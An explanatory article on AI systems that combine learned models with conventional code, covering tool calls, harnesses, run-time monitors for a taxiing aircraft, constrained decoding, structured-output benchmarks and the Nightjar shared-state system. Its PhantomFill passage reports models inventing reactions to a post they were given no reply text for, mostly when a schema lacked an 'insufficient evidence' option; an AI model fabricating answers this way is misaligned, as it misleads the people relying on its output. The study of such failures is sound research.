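# Systems that combine machine-learning models with hand-written code

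## What these systems are and who holds control in them

Many working AI systems combine learned components with conventional code. A learned component gets its behaviour from training on data. Examples include a neural network that finds a runway in a camera image and a language model that answers a customer's question. Conventional code consists of explicit instructions fixed before the program runs. In a support assistant that looks up orders, conventional code queries the database and the language model writes the answer.

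The model and the hand-written code meet at an interface, the agreed form in which data passes between them. The interface can be very narrow, as in an aircraft-taxiing demonstration by the avionics company Collins Aerospace, described in *Run-Time Assurance Architecture for Learning-Enabled Systems* (Cofer, 2020). A network estimates the centreline's position from camera images, and that estimate guides the steering. Between a language model and a program, the interface is usually text in a set format, and small choices in the format matter. Anthropic's December 2024 post *Building effective agents* gives an example from software repair. The model made mistakes with relative file paths, which start from the current folder, after it had moved to a different folder. The engineers changed the tool to require absolute paths, and the mistakes stopped.

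Control is the right to choose the system's next step or set its output. A handoff passes control from one part of the system to another, along with the state the receiving part needs to continue. For example, a program that hands a refund request to a model must also send the order details or give the model a way to fetch them.

People often call conventional code "hand-written", but the term now has to mean code that is fixed before the run, whether a person or a model wrote it. Lopopolo (2026), in *Harness engineering*, describes a product that his team at OpenAI built over five months with Codex, the company's coding agent. The repository holds about a million lines, including tests and internal tools, and no person typed any of them. This is a company's account of its own product. Böckeler (2026), of the consultancy Thoughtworks, noted in *Harness Engineering* that OpenAI has an interest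 in readers believing the account, and that it does not explain how the team verified what the product does. Whatever its quality, model-written code stays the same from run to run until someone replaces it, as human-written code does.

### Language models and tool calls

A language model is a large neural network that predicts how a text continues, one token at a time. A token is a short word or a piece of a longer one. Given the tokens so far, the model computes a probability for each possible next token. The software around it picks one, appends it and runs the model again, until the reply is complete. Many current models also take in images. *Agentic Large Language Models* (van Duijn, van der Meer and colleagues, 2026) therefore extends the term to large networks of the same design that process pictures, computer code or tool commands.

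The context window is the text that the model can take into account in one call. *From Standalone LLMs to Integrated Intelligence* (Chen, Ye and Wang, 2025) lists its finite size among the structural limits of language models, because it constrains long tasks and reasoning across many documents. A fact that is in neither the training data nor the window has no effect on the reply. Lopopolo's team found that Codex could not use decisions recorded only in chat threads or outside documents until someone wrote them into the repository. So some other part of the system has to select what enters the window at each call.

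A language model by itself produces only text, but tool calls allow that text to have effects. The program sends the model its input and a list of functions, with the name, purpose and arguments of each. The model's reply may include a structured request that names one function and fills in the arguments, such as an order lookup with a particular order number. The program runs the function, adds the result to the text and calls the model again. Only the program's conventional code accesses the order database, and it can refuse the model's request.

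The harness is the code that builds the model's input, runs the tool calls, keeps state and decides when to stop. Van Duijn and colleagues describe an agentic language model as a language model plus a harness.

### Four arrangements

Systems differ in which part calls which, and the answer largely settles where control lies.

| Arrangement | Example | What picks the next step |
|---|---|---|
| Code calls a model | In a routing example from Anthropic, a program has a model label each customer message as a general question, a refund request or a technical problem, then runs the matching branch | The code; the model's label selects among branches that already exist |
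| A model calls code | A support agent, also from Anthropic, pulls up order history and issues a refund through tool calls | The model, within limits that the harness sets |
| A model writes code that is then run | Codex wrote the checkers that now test new code in the repository Lopopolo describes | The model while it writes; the finished code once it runs |
| A monitor chooses between a learned and a conventional controller | In Cofer's demonstration a network guides a taxiing aircraft, and conventional code can slow or halt it | The monitoring code, which settles whether the network's guidance stands |

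When code calls a model, a wrong answer can do only limited damage, because the model cannot add a branch that the program lacks. If the model mislabels a refund request, for example, the program might send it to technical support. Anthropic calls these systems workflows and recommends them for well-defined tasks, where they are more predictable.

It reserves "agent" for systems in which the model directs its own process, and recommends agents for open-ended problems where nobody can predict how many steps the work will take. Agents cost more to run, and their errors can compound. A model that gets each step right 99 per cent of the time and never recovers from a mistake would complete a 50-step task about 60 per cent of the time (0.99 to the fiftieth power). Real agents do recover from some mistakes, because each tool result gives them evidence of what happened. The model still does not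 have complete control, because developers commonly add a stopping condition, such as a maximum number of rounds.

Usage of the word "agent" varies widely outside Anthropic. Willison, in *Building effective agents*, complains that most people who use it assume everyone else shares their definition. The programmer Mitchell Hashimoto defines an agent as a language model that can chat and invoke outside behaviour in a loop, without specifying who chooses the steps (*My AI Adoption Journey*, 2026, which is also the source of the phrase "harness engineering").

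When a model writes code that then runs, control passes from the model to the code. Lopopolo's team set the rules for its repository, and Codex wrote the checkers that enforce them. The checkers then constrained Codex. They reject code that breaks a rule, and their error messages, which the team worded for this purpose, put repair instructions into the model's context window. The same can happen within a single run, when a model writes a short script and the harness executes it at once. The script is fixed by the time it executes, but no one has to have seen it before the system started.

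The taxiing demonstration uses the monitored arrangement. Several monitors built from conventional algorithms estimate how far the aircraft has strayed from the centreline. One uses satellite positioning, another uses inertial sensors, and another detects edges in the camera image. A selector takes the estimate with the highest confidence, and a contingency manager issues one of three commands: normal, slow or halt. Slowing down shortens the stopping distance and gives the network time to improve its estimate. To provoke failures, the team trained a network on morning images only and ran it at four in the afternoon, and the monitoring code intervened to keep the aircraft safe. Cofer gives no count of trials, so the demonstration shows how the mechanism works but provides little evidence of how often it would work.

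The conventional part of that system can only brake. For the project's next problem, collision avoidance, Cofer sketches a design closer to a true pair of controllers. It has a conventional avoidance function beside the learned one, and a monitor and contingency manager arbitrate between them.

### Why engineers combine them

Conventional code is exact, and a person can read it to see what it will do. But somebody has to specify the behaviour first, which is harder than it sounds. McGarry, Wermter and MacIntyre, in *Hybrid Neural Systems* (1999), give the example of a rule that turns on an alarm if the temperature is above 60 and rising, or above 70. Readings of 65 and falling or 58 and rising each need a further rule, and noisy or missing sensor readings need still more. A rule-based system's performance drops sharply in situations its rules don't cover.

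For some tasks, nobody can write a specification. No engineer can define in pixel values what makes a picture show a cyclist, although almost anyone can label pictures that do. Karpathy (2017) argued in *Software 2.0* that for a large share of real-world problems, collecting examples of the desired behaviour is much easier than writing the program. In Communications of the ACM's *Neurosymbolic AI*, the IBM researcher Asim Munawar says that people have tried to encode all human knowledge by hand and failed.

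Training also leaves engineers with no text to check against their intention. This is a particular problem in aviation, where developers following DO-178C, the standard for airborne software, must show that a program implements its requirements and contains no unintended functions. In one standard check, structural coverage, engineers run the tests derived from the requirements, record which parts of the code ran, and account for any that didn't. This works because each branch of a conventional program exists for a reason that someone can state. A typical network sends every input through the same multiplications, so one test may run all of its code and reveal almost nothing. Cofer concludes that no part of a learned component's source code traces back to design intent.

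The main option is then to test the behaviour. In *Formal Analysis and Redesign of a Neural Network-Based Aircraft Taxiing System*, Fremont, Chiu and colleagues (2020) tested an experimental Boeing network that tracks runway centrelines. They described runway scenarios in a language for generating test cases, ran them in a flight simulator, and used the failures they found to retrain the network. Retraining removed several of the failure cases and improved the system overall. Such testing is useful, but it covers only the kinds of scenario that the researchers thought to describe. Testing until no doubt remains is also impractical. *Systems Theoretic Process Analysis of a Run Time Assured Neural Network Control* (2022) cites an estimate that traditional verification of an autonomous control system may take hundreds of billions of hours, where each hundred billion hours is about 11 million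 years of continuous operation.

Combining a neural network with code is attractive because the network can handle tasks that nobody can specify, while the code enforces the rules that people can specify. In Communications of the ACM, Swarat Chaudhuri of the University of Texas at Austin gives the example of a bank transfer, in which money that leaves one account must always appear in another. A few lines of code can check this for every transaction, whatever the model proposed.

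How widely this approach applies depends on whether a monitor can enforce the important requirements exactly. It can do so for "stay on the runway" but not for "give the customer a helpful answer." Even for aircraft, Cofer questions whether engineers can build monitors and backups that are simpler to verify than the learned component they guard. If they cannot, the combination only moves the verification problem from the learned component to the monitors and backups.

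### From hybrid neural systems to harness engineering

Systems of this kind are older than language models. In the 1990s, researchers combined neural networks with rule-based systems for robotics, medical diagnosis, industrial fault-finding and finance. In a survey, McGarry and colleagues sorted these systems into three groups. Unified systems use neural networks for everything, including the symbolic work. Transformational systems convert rules into a network, or a network into rules. Modular systems leave both the network and the rules as they are and pass data between them. The vast majority were modular, which McGarry and colleagues attributed to such systems being powerful and relatively easy to build. A language model with tools is modular in the same sense.

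Karpathy, who was then Tesla's director of AI, expected neural networks to keep replacing hand-written code. He described the dataset as the source code of a new kind of software, training as the compiler, and the network's weights as the finished program. Image recognition, speech and translation had already made the switch, and he predicted the same wherever the algorithm is hard to design but its results are easy to evaluate repeatedly. A typical network also has practical advantages, he wrote, such as using the same amount of computation and memory on every pass and never falling into an endless loop. But its output comes without an explanation. He wrote that engineers would often have to choose between a model they understand that is 90 per cent accurate and one they don't that is 99 per cent accurate, and that the second can fail silently.

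Tesla later made the best-known claim of such a replacement. In August 2023, Elon Musk livestreamed a drive with version 12 of the company's driver-assistance software. *Key Takeaways From Tesla CEO Elon Musk's FSD V12 Test Drive* (Kothari, 2023) reports that Musk said version 11 contained over 300,000 lines of C++ and version 12 had "basically none of that", with no line of code to make the car stop at a stop sign or slow for a speed bump. During the drive, the car nearly ran a red light before Musk intervened, and at one stop sign it slowed but did not stop.

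The lapse at the stop sign is the more instructive of the two. Tesla's head of autopilot software, Ashok Elluswamy, said that only 0.5 per cent of human drivers come to a full stop, so a network that learns from human driving learns to roll through stop signs. According to Musk, regulators insisted on full stops, and Tesla had to train the network specifically to make them. In conventional code, a short rule would meet that requirement. Some other vehicles run a conventional driving stack alongside the learned one.

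Hand-written code returned with language models, this time around the model. According to Chen and colleagues, the term "compound AI systems" first appeared in a post from Berkeley's AI research group. *Compound AI Systems Optimization* (2025) credits Zaharia and colleagues (2024) with defining them as systems that tackle AI tasks with multiple interacting components. That definition covers the taxiing aircraft. Chen and colleagues narrow it to systems with a language model at the core, which would exclude the aircraft. *Design Methodology and Performance Trade-offs Management for Distributed and Compound AI Systems* (2026) includes explicit control logic in its definition. This logic determines which component processes an input, what context it receives and how the results fit together. Conventional code therefore holds control more or less by definition, which suits workflows better than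 agents.

The term "harness engineering" dates from February 2026. On February 5, Hashimoto wrote that he had started using it for his habit of responding to each mistake an agent made with a permanent fix, either a line in its instruction file or a new tool. He knew of no accepted term for this. Lopopolo's OpenAI post with the phrase in its title followed on February 11. By February 17, Böckeler had written that the term was two weeks old, that OpenAI's post used the word "harness" only once below the title, and that the company had perhaps borrowed the term from Hashimoto as an afterthought. She liked the term but expected people to start misusing it soon.

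## Turning model output into data a program can use

A shop's program might use a language model to decide refund requests. The program stores an order as a data structure whose total is the number 49.80. The model reads only tokens, so the program must first serialise the order, which means writing it as text in an agreed notation. A common choice is JSON, which lists named fields and puts quotation marks around text but not around numbers. The program places this text in the prompt, and the model replies with text such as `{"decision": "approve", "amount": 49.80}`. A parser turns the reply into fields and values.

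The program then checks the result against a schema, a formal description of the fields and types the data must have. Here the schema requires both fields. The amount must be a number, and the decision must come from a fixed list of values, called an enum. If the reply passes, the program issues the refund. Some systems avoid converting data to text and back by letting a prompt change the program's objects directly, but ordinary tool calls always need this conversion because their arguments also arrive as text.

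Each step can lose or distort the value. Serialisation can leave out something the model needs, such as a discount that the program stores elsewhere. The choice of notation can also affect accuracy. *Token-Oriented Object Notation vs JSON* (2026) compared JSON with a more compact notation on a set of user records. The compact notation used 840 tokens instead of 1,078, but the share of correct first attempts fell from 94.8 to 90.5 per cent.

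A reply can also hit its token limit before it is complete. In *Inference for Reasoning Models*, a self-published book of measurements, Verma (2026) tested the model Qwen3-8B on 1,319 school-level maths problems from the GSM8K benchmark. With a limit of 256 tokens per reply, 59 per cent of replies were cut off and accuracy was 52 per cent. With a limit of 1,024 tokens, almost every reply finished and accuracy was 93 per cent.

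Parsing adds errors when the answer is written in ordinary prose. Verma extracted the final answers from one fixed set of replies using three plausible rules, and measured accuracy was 54.6, 87.9 or 90.4 per cent depending on the rule. The worst rule sometimes picked up a number from the middle of the working. This is a good reason to require JSON, where the answer has a named field.

The schema check catches a missing field, or a price that arrives as the text "$4.98" instead of a number. The program can then reject the reply and call the model again. But a valid reply, meaning one that meets the schema, can still contain a wrong value. *The Constraint Tax* (Ray, 2026) gives an example in which a model was asked for a 30-minute meeting with Leo. It produced a calendar entry with the right date, time, attendee and topic, but a duration of 180 minutes. The entry passed because the schema only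 required the duration to be a whole number of at least 1, and a calendar program would have booked three hours.

### Constrained decoding

Software can also stop the model from producing invalid text in the first place. This technique, constrained decoding, blocks every token that would break a given grammar or schema. It has four steps:

1. Compile the schema into an automaton, a set of states with rules for which characters may come next in each. A finite-state automaton is enough for flat data. Brackets nested to any depth need a pushdown automaton, which also remembers which brackets are still open.
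2. At each step, take the model's probabilities for the next token and set to zero every token that cannot lead to a valid output. This is the mask.
3. Renormalise, which means dividing each remaining probability by their sum so that they add up to 1 again.
4. Sample a token from the result, move the automaton to its new state and return to step 2 until the output is complete.

If p(t) is the model's probability for token t, each allowed token t gets a new probability of p(t) / S, where S is the sum of p over all allowed tokens.

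The mask must handle tokens that do not line up with the words of the grammar. *The Parser Already Knows* (Özgü, Wu and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of a formula language with the operators `bvand`, `bvlshr` and `bvor`. A model may write "b" and then "v" as separate tokens. The parser cannot move on until it has a whole operator, so a second component, the lexer, follows the text character by character. After "bv", the lexer allows a token starting with "a", "l" or "o" and blocks one starting with "x".

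Constrained decoding adds some time. Chavan (2026), in *Constrained Decoding Eliminates Structural Failures in Small LLMs*, found that the XGrammar library compiled a schema in 4 to 8 milliseconds, while the Outlines library took an average of 2 to 5 seconds. In Verma's tests, generation itself slowed by a factor of 1.05 to 1.27.

Constrained decoding also needs the model's token probabilities. *Grammar-Constrained Decoding for Structured NLP Tasks without Finetuning* (2023) noted that this ruled out OpenAI's models, because the company's interface did not expose those probabilities. OpenAI, Google and Anthropic now each offer a structured-output mode, but these modes accept only part of the JSON Schema language. *ExtractBench* (2026) tested them on 35 PDF documents with complex schemas. Claude models produced valid output for 12 to 15 of the documents when the schema was in the prompt, but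 for only 5 in structured-output mode. Providers also limit grammar compilation. In a test for *ScrapeGraphAI-100k* (2026), 1,459 calls to Claude Sonnet 4.6 failed because they exceeded the limit of 20 compilations a minute. An earlier report of that test had given a schema rejection rate of 62 per cent.

### Why masking changes the model's distribution

A constrained decoder should ideally sample from the model's distribution over complete outputs, restricted to the valid ones. Each valid output would then have its original probability divided by the total probability of all valid outputs. Masking doesn't achieve this, because it checks only whether a token can still lead to a valid output, not how likely the model is to produce one after that token.

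Özgü and colleagues show the difference with a small example. A model writes five binary digits, each 0 or 1 with equal probability, so each of the 32 possible strings has probability 1/32. The grammar accepts 00000 and every string that starts with 1, so each of the 17 valid strings should have probability 1/17. Masking, however, allows both digits at the first step, so the model writes 0 half the time, and the mask then forces four more zeros. As a result, 00000 has probability 1/2, and each of the other sixteen valid strings has probability 1/32.

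The exact correction multiplies each token's probability by the chance that the unconstrained model would then produce a valid ending. After a first 0, that chance is 1/16, because the next four digits must all be 0. After a first 1, the chance is 1. The two options therefore have weights 1/32 and 1/2, and dividing each weight by their sum gives the correct probabilities, 1/17 and 16/17.

For a real model, this chance is a sum over every possible continuation, and *GrammarRL* (2026) calls computing it generally impractical. Researchers therefore approximate it. One method, ASAp, learns from repeated samples, but it can take thousands to start converging, according to *Constrained Sampling for Language Models Should Be Easy* (2025). Özgü and colleagues instead trained a small model to predict the chance from the state of the parser and lexer. The resulting distribution was four to five times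 closer to the target than plain masking, as measured by KL divergence (the gap between two distributions), and generation took at most 1.25 times as long.

### When the schema leaves out the likeliest answer

Suppose the model in the refund program gives "approve" a probability of 0.2, "deny" 0.1 and "unclear" 0.7, and that each word is a single token. The schema allows only "approve" and "deny", so the mask removes "unclear" and renormalisation divides the other two probabilities by 0.3. "Approve" now has 0.67 and "deny" 0.33. The program receives "approve" two times in three, or every time if the decoder always takes the most likely token. The output is valid, but it doesn't show that the model had put most of its probability on "unclear".

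The schema is at fault, and the fix is to add "unclear" to its enum. The mask then removes nothing, and the probabilities stay at 0.2, 0.1 and 0.7. The program also needs a branch for the new value, such as passing the request to a person, much as it would if the model's confidence fell below a threshold. Better sampling would not help, because with one-token answers, 0.67 and 0.33 are already the exact distribution over the outputs the original schema allows.

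In *PhantomFill*, Usman (2026) tested this fix on thirteen models. Usman gave each model a social-media post with counts of likes and replies but no reply text, and asked it to describe how people had reacted, so any specific answer was invented. The models had to answer in prose, in JSON with an "insufficient evidence" option, and in JSON with required fields and no such option.

| Model | Invented an answer in prose | JSON with the option | JSON without it |
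|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.5 | 2% | 0% | 100% |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 0% | 9% | 13% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 98% | 90% | 90% |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 55% | 58% | 0% |
| Nine open-weight models | 65–100% | 60–100% | 100% |

The repair worked completely for GPT-5.5. Usman put the schema in the prompt and did not enforce it with a mask, so the model could have answered in prose instead of inventing values. Haiku answered in prose in all 40 trials, and Opus did in 39 of 53. Those answers are honest, but a program expecting JSON will treat them as crashes. The type of field also matters. In a second test, about support calls that nobody had transcribed, GPT-5.5 chose the customer's mood from an enum in all 20 trials. It never invented a quotation, because the text field let it write that none was available.

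Adding an escape value did little for the open-weight models. Usman also ran five of them under constrained decoding, with a grammar that allowed the value. In about 200 trials, they never used it for the sentiment, the themes or the quoted reaction. Usman attributes such inventions to the structured format. That explanation fits GPT-5.5 well, but it fits these models less well because they also invented answers in at least 65 per cent of prose replies. Adding a value to a schema allows the model to choose it but doesn't make the model more likely to do so. If the model gives "unclear" almost no probability, the program will keep receiving guesses.

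### Valid and correct outputs in small models

Enforcing an output format can improve the accuracy of the content as well as its validity. Chavan tested five models of 0.6 to 4 billion parameters on 14 tasks, such as reading a receipt or writing a function call. Without constraints, 11 to 14 of each model's outputs were valid, and with constraints all of them were. Content accuracy also rose, from 0.77 to 0.99 for a 1-billion-parameter Llama model under XGrammar, and from 0.87 to 0.94 for the smallest model, Qwen3-0.6B.

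The mask improved results when a model had the right content in the wrong form. On the receipt task, two models had written prices as text. The mask forced them to write numbers, and the numbers were correct. Another task needed two function calls, a web search and an email. Qwen3-0.6B made only the search, and constraints didn't fix this because the schema accepted a list of one call. The 1-billion-parameter Llama made both calls and got full marks, although the body of its email read "1. 2. 3. 4. 5." Fourteen hand-made tasks are too few to give precise rates, but they show which kinds of errors a mask can fix.

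Ray found a worse trade-off on tasks that need some working out, such as short arithmetic and tracking who holds an object. Three models of up to 1.7 billion parameters answered 1,000 problems each, once with a prompt that asked for JSON and once with an enforced schema that held only the answer. Enforcing the schema raised the share of valid outputs from 61.5 to 100 per cent but lowered answer accuracy from 19.7 to 11.0 per cent. Many of the correct answers in the prompt-only runs were in malformed objects, so the share of outputs that were both valid and correct fell only from 12.0 to 11.0 per cent. The more serious change was that valid but wrong outputs, which a program cannot detect by parsing, rose from 49.5 to 88.9 per cent.

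In Ray's calendar test, Qwen2.5-1.5B handled 200 meeting requests and always produced valid output, whether or not the decoder enforced the schema, so malformed objects cannot explain the difference in accuracy. The model got 91.5 per cent of the entries right when the schema was only requested, but 48.0 per cent when it was enforced. Of the 104 failures under enforcement, 102 had a wrong duration and no other error. Ray argues that formatting competes with reasoning in small models, but the concentration of errors in one field suggests a narrower cause, perhaps in how this decoder handled that number. SmolLM2-1.7B, by contrast, became more accurate under enforcement because its unconstrained JSON was so poor.

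Valid tool calls can be wrong in the same way. On the Berkeley Function Calling Leaderboard, a standard test, Verma found that Llama-3.1-8B and Mistral-7B always wrote valid calls, even without schema enforcement. Only about 55 per cent of the calls matched the expected function and arguments, and enforcing the schema made no difference. When no available function suited the request, Mistral-7B still made a call more than half the time.

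### Asking for a format and enforcing it

A program that needs JSON from a model can request it in the prompt, enforce it in the decoder, or do both. Verma, whose book appeared in August 2026, measured the drawbacks of each method separately on 200 GSM8K problems, with five repeats and the models' extended reasoning switched off.

| Model | Free text | JSON requested | JSON enforced | Cost of enforcement |
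|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-8B | 90.9% | 95.1% | 93.9% | 1.2 points |
| gpt-oss-20b | 73.8% | 79.5% | 75.1% | 4.4 points |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 83.9% | 80.5% | 55.2% | 25.3 points |

Verma concludes that scores fall because the decoder enforces the format, not because the prompt requests it. Lee, D'Antoni and Berg-Kirkpatrick (2026), in *The Format Tax*, reached the opposite conclusion from a larger experiment with six open-weight models, four formats and harder problems in maths, science and logic. Requesting a format lowered scores by 3.9 points on average, and enforcing it lowered them by another 1.6. Both studies tested Qwen3-8B with JSON. Requesting JSON lowered the model's score by 9.1 points on Lee and colleagues' competition maths problems, and enforcement brought the total loss to 15.6 points, but requesting JSON improved its score on Verma's school problems. Task difficulty probably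 explains part of the disagreement, and Verma's main result depends heavily on one model. Developers could not use either study's figures to predict the effect on a different model and schema.

There is more agreement on the remedy, which is to let the model reason before it formats its answer. Lee and colleagues had models answer in free text and then convert the answer in a second call. Accuracy improved significantly in 42 of 72 comparisons and worsened in 2, but the method used about twice as many tokens. *Thinking Before Constraining* (2026) does the same within one call by turning on the format constraint only after the model produces a trigger token.

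### How far the results carry over to frontier models

Ray tested nothing above 3 billion parameters and claims no scaling law. In tests of larger models, the loss of accuracy often shrinks or disappears, though not reliably. In *Capacity, Not Format*, Fan (2026) gave several commercial models hard maths problems with a long JSON schema in the prompt. Claude Sonnet 4.6 scored 88.7 per cent, against 89.3 in free text. That result is uncertain, because Sonnet scored only 60 and 63 per cent when Fan later reran the long-schema test. Fan attributes the lower scores to changes in the provider's service. Claude Haiku 4.5 fell from 88.7 to 52.5 per cent, mostly because its replies ran into the token limit. With a larger limit it scored 84.0. GPT-4o-mini lost 28 points even though its replies were not cut off. On competition problems, Claude Opus 4.7 fell from 96.2 to 91.0 per cent, a drop too small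 to be statistically significant on 133 problems.

Fan did not test token-level enforcement, but Lee and colleagues did. Claude Haiku 4.5 and Grok 4.1 Fast did no worse on average when the provider enforced JSON. GPT-5.4-nano also coped with JSON, but it lost 59 points on competition maths under an enforced XML grammar, filling the answer field with phrases such as "Proceed to solve by algebraic constraints." Lee and colleagues suspect that it was trained to produce structured output only in JSON. Size alone does not protect a model either. *Token-Oriented Object Notation vs JSON* reports that the open-weight Hermes-4-405B dropped from 92.5 to 35.0 per cent on first attempts when the decoder enforced the schema.

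The gap between valid and correct output persists in much stronger models. *The Structured Output Benchmark* (Singh, Khurdula and colleagues, 2026) tested 21 models on extracting data from text passages, scanned documents and meeting transcripts, all supplied as text. GPT-5.4 met the schema 99.3 per cent of the time and got 79.8 per cent of the values exactly right. The highest share of exactly correct values from any model was 83.0 per cent on text passages, 67.2 on scanned documents and 23.7 on meetings. Exact matching counts "United States" as wrong where the reference answer is "American", and a correct list in the wrong order also loses marks. The researchers, who work for a vendor, ran the models with reasoning off or at its minimum, so the figures are probably low for a careful deployment. But strict scoring does not explain all such errors. *Real-Time Trustworthiness Scoring for LLM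 Structured Outputs and Data Extraction* (2026) tested models including GPT-5 and Gemini 3 Pro, and found mistakes such as overlooked information and names attached to the wrong field.

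## Models that act on a running program's state

In the refund program, the model receives only the text that the program copies into its prompt, and it affects the program only through a reply that the program parses. *Sharing State Between Prompts and Programs* (Cheng, Weber and colleagues, 2025) calls this isolated state. The alternative is shared state, in which the model can read the variables of the host program (the conventional program that calls it), change objects in the program's memory and jump to another point in the code.

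The main example is a Python program that stores a graph of which papers cite which and runs a loop in which a user types questions about the graph or changes to it. With isolated state, the programmer writes a function that turns the graph into text, a schema for the reply, a function that rebuilds a graph from the reply, and a test for a field that signals the user wants to quit. The model has to write out the whole graph again even to add a single citation. With shared state, the programmer needs no conversion code and instead writes a few English sentences inside the loop, telling the model to carry out the query, update the graph, and break out of the loop if the user wants to stop.

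### Values, effects and handlers

The MIT team built this into Nightjar, a system that runs Python programs with prompts embedded in them. Its design is based on what the team calls a natural function interface, a three-part specification of how a prompt and its host program interact.

Values are the data that the model and the program can exchange. They pass numbers, strings and other simple data directly. They pass a list or a graph as a reference, a short identifier that the model can use to request parts of the object.

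Effects are requests from the model to the host program. The general version of the interface has six. `Lookup` reads a variable and `Assign` sets one. `Deref` reads an object in memory, `Ref` creates one and `Set` changes one. `Goto` jumps to a labelled point in the program.

Conventional code, organized into handlers, carries out these requests. After most effects, the handler returns the result to the model and lets it resume, as in an ordinary tool call. After a `Goto`, the handler cancels the rest of the model's turn and the program continues from the label. The interface differs from ordinary tool calling in that handlers can cancel the model's turn.

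Each prompt also limits which variables the model may read, which it may set, and which labels it may jump to. The programmer marks a readable variable with angle brackets, as in `<query>`, and a variable to be set with an added colon, as in `<:response>`. If the model tries to look up anything else, the handler returns an error message. The handler also doesn't let the model finish until `response` has a value. The available labels depend on where the prompt appears in the program, so `break` is available only inside a loop. Python has no goto command, so Nightjar rewrites the program to add exception-handling blocks that serve as labels.

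These sets restrict variable names but don't protect the objects the names refer to. The example prompt marks the graph as readable and only `response` as settable, yet the model is supposed to change the graph. It can because `Set` accepts any reference the model holds. Permission to read a changeable object therefore includes permission to change its contents.

### From the first query to the end of the loop

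The main results come from a version of Nightjar adapted to Python. This version replaces the five effects that handle data with `Eval`, which evaluates a Python expression, and `Exec`, which runs a block of Python code. It also replaces `Goto` with `Break`, `Continue`, `Return` and `Raise`.

Cheng and colleagues show a trace for the query "Update the graph so paper 5 cites paper 14." Python reads the query and passes control to the model at the prompt. The model evaluates `query`, inspects the graph's type and documentation, and prints its contents. For each paper, the graph stores the set of papers that cite it, so the model adds 5 to the set for paper 14 by executing `graph.edges[14].add(5)`. It sets `response` to "Updated", reads the set back, finds 5 in it, and reports that it has finished. Python resumes at the next line and prints the response.

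The loop then reads the next query, "Exit, please." The model evaluates `query` and, after some more inspection, issues `Break`. The handler moves execution to the first line after the loop and does not resume the model. The print statements never run, and the program ends.

The update took 14 effects and the exit took 10, most of them spent inspecting a graph irrelevant to leaving the loop. Each effect needs another pass through the model. The finished version of Nightjar loads the types and values of the marked variables into the prompt at the start. On the team's benchmark, this reduced Claude Sonnet 4's average from 27.9 effects to 8.9, and its time from 71 seconds to 26.

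### How well Nightjar works

The team tested the citation program on a graph of 25 papers with six queries. Nightjar's pass rate, the average share of checks passed, was 0.83, against 0.33 for the isolated version. It took 77 seconds instead of 31. The isolated version did badly largely because the model had to reproduce the entire graph to change one entry. A programmer could have given the model an "add citation" tool instead, so the gap would probably shrink with a better way of isolating state.

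On graphs of fewer than 100 papers, the isolated version was generally faster and cheaper. Beyond 1,000 papers, the text of the graph no longer fit in GPT-4.1's context window, so the isolated version could not answer any query, while Nightjar could still fetch the parts it needed.

No benchmark for shared state existed, so the team built one from 25 programs, some adapted from other tools' documentation. The programs perform tasks such as parsing a coffee order, updating a menu's inventory and solving Wordle puzzles. The team ran each program five times with each of two models from spring 2025. It compared the programs with hand-written isolated versions, and with the same versions plus a code interpreter from the model's provider. The interpreter could compute but could not access the host program's variables.

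| Model and method | Pass rate | Average time |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4, isolated | 0.78 | 8.0 s |
| Claude Sonnet 4, isolated with code interpreter | 0.66 | 36.8 s |
| Claude Sonnet 4, Nightjar | 0.85 | 25.9 s |
| GPT-4.1, isolated | 0.74 | 4.5 s |
| GPT-4.1, isolated with code interpreter | 0.72 | 50.3 s |
| GPT-4.1, Nightjar | 0.78 | 19.6 s |

The paper summarises these results as 4 to 19 per cent higher accuracy, meaning percentage points, at 0.4 to 4.3 times the runtime. The 19-point gain and the 0.4 figure come from the comparison with the code interpreter. Compared with the plain isolated version, Nightjar gained 7 points with Sonnet 4 and took more than three times as long; with GPT-4.1 it gained 4 points and took more than four times as long. The programs became shorter, from an average of 42.0 lines to 25.1, which the paper gives as a 39.6 per cent reduction. The saving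 for individual programs ranged from 0 to 60 lines.

Some of the accuracy gain comes from running Python rather than sharing state. A comparison on the programs that needed no special Python features separated the two effects. Sonnet 4 scored 0.76 when it could evaluate expressions only in isolation and 0.85 when the expressions could use the program's variables. GPT-4.1 scored 0.72 and 0.70, so sharing gave it no advantage. On the GSM8K maths problems, where there is no useful state to share, Nightjar scored 0.93 with GPT-4.1 and OpenAI's isolated code interpreter scored 0.92.

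Nightjar also needs a capable model. With the open-weight gpt-oss-20b, its pass rate was 0.40, below the isolated version's 0.68. In another variant, a model replaced each prompt with Python code before the program ran. This variant scored 0.36 with Sonnet 4 and 0.45 with GPT-4.1, because the generated code could not adapt to values that appeared during the run.

The team examined all 125 runs for each model. Sonnet 4 passed every check in 82 runs and GPT-4.1 in 69. Faulty reasoning or arithmetic caused 41 of Sonnet's failures and 47 of GPT-4.1's. Incorrect operations on the program's state caused one of Sonnet's failures and five of GPT-4.1's. GPT-4.1 also triggered 323 error messages, compared with 11 for Sonnet, mostly by choosing the wrong effect. It usually corrected the mistake, but after 59 of the errors it ignored the message and did something else.

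One failed run shows why error messages are not enough. Asked to make paper 5 cite paper 14, the model confused the direction of the graph and checked whether 14 already cited 5. It did, so the model finished without adding anything. Every effect in the trace was legitimate, and no handler had a reason to object. (The paper describes this as an update in the wrong direction, but the trace contains no change to the graph.)

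### Code as a way of acting

`Exec` is one example of a method in which the model acts by writing a short program that an interpreter runs. Most such systems run the program in a separate environment instead of inside the host.

An early form was the program-aided language model. To find how many good apples remain from 12 crates of 48 if 37 are bruised, the model writes `12 * 48 - 37`, and Python returns 539. *Code as Agent Harness* (Fu, Wei and colleagues, 2026) explains that language models are often good at proposing steps but unreliable at carrying out symbolic or arithmetic ones. A program also leaves intermediate results that other software can check.

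CodeAct, published in 2024, extended the idea from calculation to action. The model writes code that calls tools, reads the output and then writes more code. *The Bitter Lesson of Tool Calling* (Patel, Sen and colleagues, 2026) reports that CodeAct achieved up to 20 per cent higher success than other formats on tasks with several tools, with 30 per cent fewer turns. The advantage comes from loops, conditions and variables, which a single JSON tool call lacks.

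Model providers now offer this as programmatic tool calling. In the version Anthropic documents, Claude writes a Python script in which each permitted tool is a function, and the script runs in a sandbox, an environment cut off from the developer's system. When the script reaches a tool function, it pauses and the service sends a request to the developer's program, which runs the tool and returns the result. The script then continues, and the model receives only its final output. This exchange resembles Nightjar's effects and handlers, except that the request comes from the script.

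### Why keeping data out of the context window saves tokens

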